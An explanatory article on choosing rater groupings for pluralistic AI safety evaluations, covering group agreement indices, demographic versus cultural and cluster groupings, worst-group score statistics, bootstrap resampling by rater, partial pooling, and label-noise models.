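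On the other hand, usable information can detect a difference in strictness that the GAI mostly misses. Suppose members of a group have an 80 percent chance of calling a comment toxic for half of the comments and a 40 percent chance for the other half. For outsiders, the chances are 60 and 20 percent. A model that flags nothing would have a group score of 0.40 with members and 0.60 with outsiders. Yet the GAI is only 1.08, from an alpha of 0.167 and an XRR of 0.154, because the correction for chance allows for each group's overall flagging rate. With equal numbers of members and outsiders, knowing a rater's group adds 0.024 nats of usable information. An evaluator who relied on the GAI alone might drop this grouping despite the 20-point gap between members and outsiders.

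The amount of usable information depends on the model and its training data. On a hate speech dataset with 864 raters, Sorensen and colleagues found that the importance of religion to a rater provided 0.010 nats of usable information by itself, but 18 attributes including this one provided only 0.003. The full set can't contain less information than one of its attributes, so the model must have failed to use some of it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a grouping is irrelevant, especially when the model had few raters to learn from.

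### Regions against moral clusters

In D3CODE, Davani and colleagues calculated the GAI for the same raters grouped by region and by moral cluster, so the two groupings can be compared directly. The GAI ranged from 1.00 to 1.36 across the eight regions and from 0.75 to 1.46 across the six moral clusters, which were based on questionnaire answers.

Neither regions nor moral clusters were consistently more cohesive. The most and least cohesive groups were both moral clusters. After correction for multiple tests, three regions (North America, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe) and one moral cluster were significantly above 1. The moral cluster at 0.75, significantly below 1, contains the people who agreed least with the questionnaire's statements. Rejecting the same statements evidently doesn't make them judge offensiveness alike.

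If an evaluator could use only one of these groupings for D3CODE, region would be safer, because no region scored below 1 and the average was higher (1.18 against 1.05). But the score of 1.46 shows that some people with similar values rate alike, a pattern that grouping by region would miss.

### Profile clusters against demographic groups

Sorensen and colleagues compared profile clusters with demographic groups on three large datasets: DICES, the hate speech data, and OpinionQA, a survey of political and social opinions in the United States. The table shows usable information in nats. The last column shows the results when the model is given examples of the person's past ratings, up to 16 for DICES and 32 for the others.

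| Dataset | Best single demographic attribute | All demographics | 2 clusters | 4 clusters | 8 clusters | Past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 0.002 (country) | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.093 | 0.098 | 0.105 |
| Hate speech | 0.010 (importance of religion) | 0.003 | −0.004 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.079 |
| OpinionQA | 0.091 (ideology) | 0.128 | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.121 | 0.158 |

On all three datasets, profile clusters did better than the best single demographic grouping with at least as many groups. Two clusters were enough on DICES, where they kept 60 percent of the information in a person's past ratings. On OpinionQA, two clusters kept 51 percent according to the paper's text, but 56 percent when calculated from its table of losses. The hate speech data needed four clusters, because two did no better than having no information at all.

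The clusters also differed in how closely they matched demographics. In OpinionQA, one cluster contained almost only self-described conservatives and the other mostly liberals, although the algorithm had no access to anyone's politics. Grouping these respondents by ideology instead would lose little, and people would recognize the groups. In DICES, the four clusters cut across gender, age, race, education and country, so no demographic grouping could replace them.

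The comparison favors clusters, because a cluster label summarizes a person's past ratings, while a demographic label requires none. It is fairer to conclude that a few clusters preserve much of the information in past ratings, and that this is usually more than demographics provide.

On OpinionQA, demographics also did better in combination than one at a time, and all 11 attributes together beat even eight clusters. Adding the demographics to an individual value profile raised usable information from 0.117 to 0.158, as much as 32 past ratings provided. The same addition didn't help on the other two datasets. The results are also less clear for smaller datasets, and none of the clusterings improved predictions on about 3,100 British opinion ratings.

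### Demographics against culture

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) compares demographics with cultural zones across eight datasets. The zones come from the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two scales derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. The Philippines, for instance, falls in the Latin American zone. Raters did not take the survey, so a rater's zone reflects a country's values. The researchers preferred to use the country where the rater was born or had lived longest, but half of the datasets recorded only current residence or nationality.

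They used a multilevel model, which treats each rating as the sum of several parts:

rating = overall average + rater's tendency + item's severity + remaining error

A rater's tendency is how far their ratings are above or below average. If adding a grouping to the model reduces the variance in these tendencies by 5 percent, the grouping accounts for 5 percent of the consistent differences between raters. The table shows this reduction separately for each basis for grouping. Demographics here means age, gender and, where the dataset recorded it, ethnicity.

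| Dataset | Demographics | Cultural zones |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in AI-generated images (the data of Rastogi and colleagues) | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% |
| Raters' own chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Chatbot safety (DICES, 990 conversations) | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Hate speech, mostly one zone | 10.5% (not significant) | 1.7% (not significant) |
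| Offensive comments (D3CODE) | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Toxic comments, five nationalities | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) |
| Severity of harmful topics | 1.6% | 3.3% |

The averages for demographics and zones are almost the same, at about 5 percent each. Some of the variation between datasets comes from differences in who the raters were. Demographics look weak in D3CODE partly because it has no data on ethnicity, and zones could hardly matter in a hate speech dataset where 97 percent of the raters belonged to the same zone. The two groupings are not interchangeable, because adding zones to a model that already included demographics improved it significantly in six of the eight datasets.

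Saakyan and colleagues argue that multilevel models suit most existing datasets better than the GAI does, because agreement-based methods need large samples from every group, while a multilevel model can estimate the effects of age, gender and culture together. That is a good reason to use a multilevel model when groups are small. But the model as they use it mainly detects whether a group rates higher or lower than others. The GAI would better detect a group whose members share a distinctive view of particular items without rating higher or lower overall.

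In a multilevel analysis of DICES, demographics accounted for 7.4 percent of the differences between raters, but they gave Sorensen and colleagues' prediction model almost no usable information. These results can both be true because differences between raters are only part of the variation in ratings, and the prediction model had only about 80 people from whom to learn what, for example, young Asian women have in common. An evaluator with a pool that size could reasonably treat the first result as evidence of a small difference between groups and the second as a reason not to guess anyone's ratings from their demographics.

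### Explaining disagreement is different from deserving a score

A group that passes these tests shouldn't necessarily get its own score. Suppose a company recruits half its raters through a platform that gave them outdated instructions. Those raters would agree with one another more than with the other half, and knowing a rater's platform would improve predictions of their ratings. The company should correct the instructions and collect the ratings again. Prabhakaran and colleagues mention a lack of training in one rater pool as an example of disagreement that a developer may not want to preserve.

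An evaluator may also need to report a score for a group that rates no differently from anyone else. If the purpose is to check how a model treats a community that has been poorly served before, finding no gap is a useful result, and readers can't see it if the evaluator dropped the group for having a GAI of 1. None of these tests uses the model under evaluation, so they show only how raters differ from one another. The evaluator has to calculate group scores to learn how the model differs from the raters.

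A grouping that explains little disagreement on average can still affect the label for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the Inglehart-Welzel map into four quadrants and looked for items that most raters would probably call unsafe in exactly one quadrant. A developer who recruited nobody from that quadrant would probably label such an item safe. These items made up 11 to 14 percent of the four largest datasets they checked.

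Some of these items could meet the definition by chance. If four identical groups of five raters judged items that each person had a 20 percent chance of calling unsafe, about 8 or 9 percent of the items would meet it. Under a stricter threshold, the observed share drops to about 3 percent. DICES provides better evidence because it has about 52 raters per conversation in only two quadrants. Of its 130 sensitive conversations, 107 were unsafe only to the quadrant with traditional and survival values, and 23 only to the other. Chance would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided split if both groups had the same standards.

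### Items that cannot reveal a difference

All these tests can miss a real difference if the items don't let raters show it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* for preference data, in which people choose their favorite of several chatbot answers. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about everyday requests such as travel advice. For each request, they prepared answers that reflected opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones. People's choices varied widely within every country.

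The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values. When a model gave four answers to one request, on average only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional answer and 30 percent included one reflecting survival values. A person who would have preferred a kind of answer missing from the set had to choose something else.

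This would weaken any comparison between groups. Suppose that when a traditional answer is available, religious raters choose it 70 percent of the time and secular raters 30 percent. If only 15 percent of the sets include one, the difference across all the sets is 0.15 × 40 = 6 percentage points. An evaluator could easily conclude that religion has little to do with what people want from a chatbot.

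As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to appear in it. They did this by asking one model to write four answers representing diverse values. Traditional answers then appeared in 60 percent of sets, which would raise the difference in the example to 24 points. They used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare groups on the same items.

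The same problem can affect toxicity tests. If every comment is either an obvious slur or a polite greeting, strict and lenient raters will give the same labels, and no grouping will appear to matter. Choosing items that people are likely to dispute avoids this problem but can make group differences larger than they would be in ordinary use. Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to images on which earlier raters had split evenly, and half the comments in D3CODE were selected for likely disagreement, so both datasets may have this bias. An evaluator can use disputed items to find out whether groups differ and a random sample of real traffic to estimate how often the difference matters.

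## How the choice of groups changes which group scores worst

The choice of groups affects which group scores worst and how low its score is. Some of this effect is arithmetic and would remain with unlimited data. The rest comes from chance, which has a larger effect when groups are small and numerous.

### What splitting a group does

A group's score is the weighted mean of its parts' scores. If group g consists of m parts that don't overlap:

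S(g) = w₁ × S(part 1) + … + wₘ × S(part m)

Each weight w is the part's share of the raters in g. Splitting a group can therefore lower the worst-group score but never raise it, as in the eight-rater example. For the same reason, the gap can grow but never shrink. Suppose 50 older raters have a group score of 0.70, with 40 who agree with the model on 75 percent of items and ten who agree on 50 percent. Splitting them into these two groups lowers the worst-group score to 0.50, although the model and the ratings have not changed.

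Worst-group scores from coarse and fine groupings are therefore not comparable. If one developer reports 0.66 across two age bands and another reports 0.58 across 16 combinations of age, race and gender, the second model could still be the better one for every group. Even when the evaluator tests two models on the same raters, the grouping can decide which model looks better. In this invented example, the four groups are equal in size:

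| Group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal members of the targeted community | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Liberal non-members | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Conservative members | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Conservative non-members | 0.60 | 0.68 |

When the evaluator groups raters by ideology, model A's worst-group score is 0.70 and model B's is 0.66. When the evaluator groups them by membership, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.67. Combining the two attributes lowers A's score to 0.60, while B's is 0.66.

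The rule applies only when one grouping subdivides the other. Neither gender nor ideology subdivides the other, so either grouping could have the lower minimum. Wu and Bodhwani add that the weighted mean works only for groups that don't overlap and together include everyone. If Black women count in both a "Black" group and a "women" group, the weights no longer add up to 1.

The rule also requires a score that averages over individual raters or ratings. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) defines disaggregated evaluation in terms of such scores. Balanced accuracy, the mean of a model's accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones, is not such an average. Suppose one group labels 100 comments toxic and 900 harmless, and the model matches 90 percent of the toxic labels and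 50 percent of the harmless ones. Another group labels 900 comments toxic and 100 harmless, and the model matches 50 percent of the toxic labels and 90 percent of the harmless ones. Each group has a balanced accuracy of 0.70. If the groups are merged, the model matches 540 of 1,000 labels of each kind, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54, so splitting these raters would raise the worst-group score from 0.54 to 0.70.

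### Equal treatment of coarse and fine groups

For some tasks, it is impossible to treat groups equally under every grouping, so a developer has to choose which grouping to use. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) studies software that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one, which sometimes appears to show a person of a different race. One of the paper's fairness conditions, representation demographic parity, requires the share of faces that stay in their original group to be the same for every group.

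Jalal and colleagues prove that no algorithm can meet this condition both when people are divided into White and Asian and when they are divided into White, South Asian and East Asian, unless the blurred photographs always distinguish South Asian from East Asian faces. Suppose 80 percent of the faces in each of the three finer groups come back in the right group, and 10 percent of South Asian faces come back as East Asian and vice versa. These mix-ups are errors only in the finer division. In the coarser division, 90 percent of Asian faces come back in the right group, but only 80 percent of White faces do.

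Rater scores don't have this problem, because whether the model matches a rater's label doesn't depend on the rater's group. If all the fine groups have the same score, any coarser group made from them has that score too. In principle, an evaluator could therefore check only the finest grouping available, but the finest groups have too few raters for reliable scores.

### How chance lowers the minimum

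Suppose a model truly agrees with every group on 70 percent of items. The measured scores will still vary, and one group will score lowest. The table shows the average lowest score under two assumptions. In the middle column, every group's score has a standard error of 5 points. In the last column, the evaluator divides 100 raters equally among the groups, and individual raters' agreement with the model has a standard deviation of 15 points. Both columns assume normally distributed, independent errors.

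| Number of groups | Average lowest score, standard error of 5 | Average lowest score, 100 raters divided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| 4 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| 8 | 62.9 | 64.0 |
| 16 | 61.2 | 59.4 |

The last column falls faster because dividing the same raters into more groups also makes each group's score less precise. Chance widens the gap between the highest and lowest scores by twice as much as it lowers the lowest score, because it also raises the highest score by the same amount. Sixteen groups with identical true scores and a standard error of 5 points would have an average gap of about 18 points.

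Chance also affects which group scores lowest. If one of eight groups has a true score of 65, the others have true scores of 70, and each measured score has a standard error of 5, the truly worst group would have the lowest measured score only about 38 percent of the time.

### Why the evaluator should resample raters

An evaluator can estimate these errors from real data with the bootstrap, which draws many random samples with replacement and recalculates the scores for each. The evaluator has to draw all of a rater's ratings together rather than single ratings, because one person's ratings tend to be alike.

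An evaluator who resamples single ratings instead of raters can be far too confident about which group scored worst. Suppose 20 raters each label 100 comments, their average agreement with the model is 70 percent, and the standard deviation between raters is 15 points. If the 2,000 ratings were independent, the standard error would be √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 2,000), or about 1 point. The correct standard error for a new sample of raters is 15 ÷ √20, or about 3.4 points.

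The procedure has four steps:

1. From each group, draw as many raters as it has, with replacement, and keep all the ratings of each person drawn.
2. Recalculate every group score and note which group is lowest.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Report the spread of each group's score and how often each group came last.

The evaluator can also resample comments to account for how they were chosen, using the same draw for every group so that an unusually hard set affects them all. The bootstrap is unreliable for very small groups. With three raters, it underestimates the standard error by about 18 percent and can't reflect opinions that none of the three holds.

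### How often the worst group stays worst

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured these effects in prompt optimization, where software rewrites the instructions for a language model and keeps the version that scores best. Developers often report the result as a gain in the worst-group score. The study grouped comments by the identity they mention or by language, and texts by genre. The worst-group score has the same statistical problems when the groups consist of raters, and may be less stable, because most evaluations have far fewer raters than comments.

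In one test, Marchenko and Somov compared 36 prompts with the original on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity. The comments were about eight identities, including Black, white, Muslim and LGBTQ people. The best prompt raised the worst-group score by 1.9 points. But they calculated that even if none of the 36 were truly better than the original, the best would appear to gain 2.7 points on average by chance.

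They then resampled the comments 4,000 times. For the median prompt, the group with the lowest observed score stayed lowest in only 47 percent of the resamples. Small or unequal groups can't explain this, because each identity had about 200 toxic and 200 harmless comments. On the other two benchmarks, where one group was clearly the hardest, the figure was above 90 percent.

Marchenko and Somov also split the CivilComments test in half many times and compared prompts on each half. Differences in the worst-group score found on one half also appeared on the other 60 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for differences in the average score across groups.

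To isolate the effect of the number of groups, the researchers used MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another. Of 22 optimized prompts, 17 were significantly better than the original on the whole test. When the researchers divided the same examples at random into ten groups, typically none of the 22 significantly improved the worst-group score. The average difference between prompts was as large as before, but the lowest score among ten smaller groups was too noisy to show it.

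The worst-group score can also understate an improvement. In a test with comments in six languages, one prompt raised the score for Amharic, originally the lowest, by 6.1 points. The German score fell slightly and became the new lowest, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting both the change in the worst-group score and the gain for the group that originally scored lowest.

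### Audits that disagree about the worst group

Studies have produced conflicting findings about whose ratings language models match least. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) describes three earlier audits of offensiveness or hate speech ratings. One found the best match with white people and women, but another found no advantage for women in the same dataset. A third, on different data, found a better match with Asian Americans than with white people.

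Alipour and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets totaling 219,359 ratings. For each post, they averaged the ratings from each racial group, then measured how strongly the averages correlated with the model's ratings. Black raters had the lowest correlation in four datasets and Asian raters in the fifth. The models matched women better than men in four datasets and worse in one. The only consistent difference they found was a lower correlation for Black raters than for white raters.

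Correlations of this kind favor large groups, because an average over several people is less noisy than one person's rating, and white raters made up 62 to 83 percent of each dataset. A second analysis avoids this problem by checking whether the model matched each individual rating. It also adjusts for the post's difficulty, the rater's sensitivity and how closely the rater agreed with their own group. Black raters again had a lower match rate than white raters. If the rate for white raters was 60 percent, the result implies a rate of about 57 percent for Black raters. But the estimate for Asian raters was slightly lower still, so changing the method changed which group scored worst.

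The demographic variables and the choice of dataset explained very little of whether the model matched a rating (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). Adding the other factors raised the pseudo-R² to 0.213. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports a similar result for three language models on four datasets, where disagreement among the human raters was the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with them.

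Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, used a less direct measure. For each rating, they calculated how surprising the label was given the model's probabilities, and summarized each rater by the quartiles of their scores. They summarized the model in the same way, using only "ghost predictions", which are labels that no human gave the item. Then they found the quarter of raters whose profiles most resembled the model's. If group membership made no difference, about 25 percent of every group would be in that quarter.

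The raters came from the 21-country pool behind D3CODE, and the researchers compared the ten largest combinations of age, gender and region. When they built the profiles from this pool's own data, the results depended on the model:

| Model | Group least like the model | Group most like the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Latin American men, 18–30 (20%) | Women from Oceania, 30–50 (35%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sub-Saharan African men, 18–30 (13%) | Men from the Indian cultural sphere, 30–50 (34%) |
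| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Women from the Indian cultural sphere, 18–30 (22%) | Arab men, 18–30 (29%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sub-Saharan African men, 18–30 (18%) | Women from the Indian cultural sphere, 18–30 (32%) |

Young women from the Indian cultural sphere were the group least similar to one Qwen model and most similar to the other. With ten groups of about 150 people each, chance would produce a lowest share of around 20 percent, and only the 13 percent for Llama 3.2 1B is clearly lower than that.

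Lai and colleagues then built the models' profiles from three other datasets and compared them with the same raters. Young sub-Saharan African men were now the least similar group in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, at 21 or 22 percent. The researchers attribute this to a bias that the models acquired from similar training data. But the 12 results are far from independent, because they all use the same raters. The published shares for this group are all multiples of 1/676, and 676 is four times its 169 members. This suggests that the researchers compared every model with one combined set of rater profiles, which would make the results similar whatever the model. The profiles also don't capture agreement on individual items, so a rater could have the same quartiles as the model and disagree with it on every post.

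Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, compared F1, an accuracy measure, with a measure based on uncertainty. They tested 11 models on two hate speech datasets, SBIC and CREHate, and divided the raters into white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. The models usually had higher F1 scores on women's labels than on men's. The uncertainty measure is the model's error on a rater's label minus its error on the majority label, allowing for the model's confidence. The researchers counted how often this difference was negative, zero or positive in each group, then compared these frequencies with those for all raters.

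On SBIC, a non-white group had the most unusual pattern for all 11 models, and for six of them that group was clearly non-white men. On CREHate, non-white men had the least unusual pattern for ten of the 11. The measure itself may partly explain this, because a large group mostly determines the overall pattern, so a small group is more likely to look unusual. The difference is also zero whenever a rater agrees with the majority, whatever the model predicts. A group can therefore stand out because it disagrees with other raters rather than because the model performs badly for it.

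Urbinati and colleagues also used k-means to group the raters into four clusters for each model, based on each rater's distribution of these differences over 40 intervals. The demographic makeup of the clusters varied with the model, so an evaluator who compared two models by their worst clusters would be comparing scores from different people. The clusters also depend on how raters' labels relate to the model's predictions, so the scores would have to come from held-out ratings.

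### When a gap doesn't show worse treatment

Even a gap that persists in new data may not mean that the model treats one group worse. Pfohl and colleagues study predictions about people, such as patients' health, and show that a model that predicts as well as the data allow will usually score differently across groups because the groups' cases differ. For rater groups, the explanation for a gap depends on whether everyone labeled the same items.

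Suppose the model agrees with all raters on 90 percent of clear comments and 60 percent of borderline ones. Clear comments made up 80 percent of what group A labeled but only 40 percent of what group B labeled. The group scores are:

A: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.84

B: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.72

The gap of 0.12 comes entirely from the mix of comments. Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison that would reveal this. The evaluator reweights the whole population's ratings to match one group's mix, then subtracts the resulting score from that group's actual score. With group B's mix, the whole population's score would also be 0.72, so the difference is zero.

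Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census survey data. Adjusting for people's other characteristics explained more of the racial differences in model performance for predicting who earned over $50,000 than for predicting who had public health insurance. They warn that the adjustment can hide a model's faults. In the example, the model might do poorly on borderline comments only because its developer trained it on too few of them. Group B would then have a legitimate complaint, even though the adjusted difference would be zero. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the adjusted comparison together with the ordinary scores.

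If a screening test removed the strictest raters from one group but not from another, both the ordinary and the adjusted comparisons could be wrong. The evaluator can't correct this without knowing or assuming how the screening worked.

When all groups label the same items, the mix of items can't explain a gap in their scores, so the groups must differ in how they judge the items or in how much their members disagree among themselves. The gap shows whose judgments the model reflects, which is a concern if the developer promised to reflect everyone's. It doesn't show that the model discriminates between raters, because the model gives everyone the same answer.

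### Fewer groups and an honest interval

The easiest remedy is to choose a few groupings in advance and make sure each group is large enough. If individual raters' agreement has a standard deviation of 15 points, a standard error of 3 points requires 25 raters per group, and a standard error of 1.5 points requires 100. The drawback is that the evaluator will miss a badly served group outside the chosen groupings. An evaluator can reduce this risk by exploring other groupings and using new ratings to test any group that appears badly served.

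Another remedy is to report the uncertainty about which group scores worst. Suppose two groups have scores of 0.66 and 0.68, each with a standard error of 0.03. The first would come last in about 68 percent of resamples and the second in about 32 percent, so the evaluator should say that either group could be the one that scores worst. This is less useful to a developer with the budget to help only one group, but it avoids spending that whole budget on the wrong one.

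Extra ratings can also go to the groups that most need them. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) estimates each group's average rating by combining a language model's ratings with a small number of human ones. The method predicts the model's error from raters' demographics and collects more human ratings from the groups with high predicted error. With GPT-5.2, the hardest group was people aged 50 or over. On a politeness task, the method collected an average of 12.2 ratings from this group instead of 9.2, and the error in the group's estimated average fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points. But other groups received fewer ratings, and the mean error across three age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points. On an offensiveness task, the error for the oldest group fell by only 0.4 points, while the mean error rose by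 2.2.

### Partial pooling of small groups

Partial pooling moves each group's score toward the overall average, and moves it further when the group has few raters. In a simple version:

pooled score = overall average + k × (group score − overall average)

k = V ÷ (V + U ÷ n)

Here V is the variance of the groups' true scores, U is the variance between raters within a group, and n is the number of raters in the group. Suppose the overall average is 70, the true group scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and raters' scores within a group have a standard deviation of 15. A group of four raters scores 50 and a group of 50 raters scores 60. For the small group, k is 0.14 and the pooled score is 67.2. For the large group, k is 0.67 and the pooled score is 63.3. The larger group now scores worst, because four raters provide little evidence that their group differs from everyone else.

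*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) uses a related method to analyze chatbot safety ratings by 252 people, including ten Indigenous raters. Its multilevel models pool individual raters and conversations but estimate a separate effect for each demographic group, with a wide prior that pulls small groups only weakly toward the average. Race and gender had no clear effects on their own. In combination, East Asian women were 53.5 percent less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to give a rating other than safe.

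The results also show why small groups need stronger pooling. The odds of not calling a conversation safe were an estimated 2.6 times as high for raters in the category "other" as for white raters. But that category had only seven people: four from Middle Eastern or North African backgrounds, two who declined to give their race, and one who chose "other". The researchers had merged them to protect their anonymity. To pool across groups, an evaluator would have to treat the group effects as draws from a common distribution and estimate its variance.

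The drawback of pooling is that it can understate how badly a model serves a small group. If the true score of the group of four was 50, the pooled score of 67.2 would hide most of the problem. The evaluator should therefore publish the unpooled score and the number of raters alongside the pooled score, and recruit more people from any small group with a very low score.

### Separating group differences from rater error

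Careless raters can lower a group's score too. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that tries to separate carelessness from genuine differences between groups. It assumes that each group has one true label for each item, and that each rater either gives their group's label or, at a rate specific to that rater, ignores the item and answers from habit. The model estimates the labels and these error rates together. A rater who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group gets a low error rate, while one who disagrees with everyone gets a high one.

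In simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, NUTMEG's estimates of reliability had an average correlation of 0.81 with raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes one true label for everyone.

NUTMEG needs many ratings per item when a group is small. In another simulation, two groups disagreed on 20 percent of items and raters answered carelessly 10 percent of the time. When the minority made up 30 percent of the raters, NUTMEG recovered 92 percent of the minority's labels with five ratings per item. When the minority made up 10 percent, it recovered 72 percent with five ratings and 89 percent with 15. Copying the majority's labels would have been right for about 80 percent of items, so the 72 percent result was worse than ignoring the minority's ratings.

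On real data, cleaning the labels with NUTMEG helped a second model predict politeness ratings when Ivey and colleagues grouped people by age, gender or education, but not when they grouped them by race. It made no significant difference to predictions of offensiveness ratings. Like STABLEVAL, NUTMEG could mistake a few group members who recognize a coded insult for careless raters. An evaluator can use the method as a check by calculating the group scores with and without the raters it marks as unreliable. If removing them changes which group scores worst, the evaluator should read their ratings before deciding whether to exclude them.

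### Several groupings side by side

Reporting results for several groupings together shows readers how much the conclusion depends on the choice of grouping. Each worst-group score also needs to be compared with chance, which the evaluator can do by shuffling the raters into random groups of the same sizes, as in a permutation test. The table shows an invented evaluation with 120 raters, an overall score of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15 between raters, in which all the comments are about one community.

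| Grouping | Groups | Raters in the smallest group | Worst-group score | Average lowest score in random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 60 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Age band | 3 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Membership in the targeted community | 2 | 30 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Race and gender | 12 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Of the two low scores, 0.61 for members and 0.62 for one of the 12 intersectional groups, only the members' score is good evidence of a problem. The lowest score among random groups of ten would average 0.62, so the intersectional group's score is no lower than chance would produce. Among random groups the size of the member and non-member groups, the lowest score would average 0.69, which is higher than the members' score.

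Reporting more groupings also makes it more likely that one will produce a low score by chance, so the evaluator should name the main grouping before calculating any scores. A score similar to those of the random groups doesn't prove that the model serves the group well. One of the 12 intersectional groups could have a true score of 0.60, and ten raters would be too few to show it.
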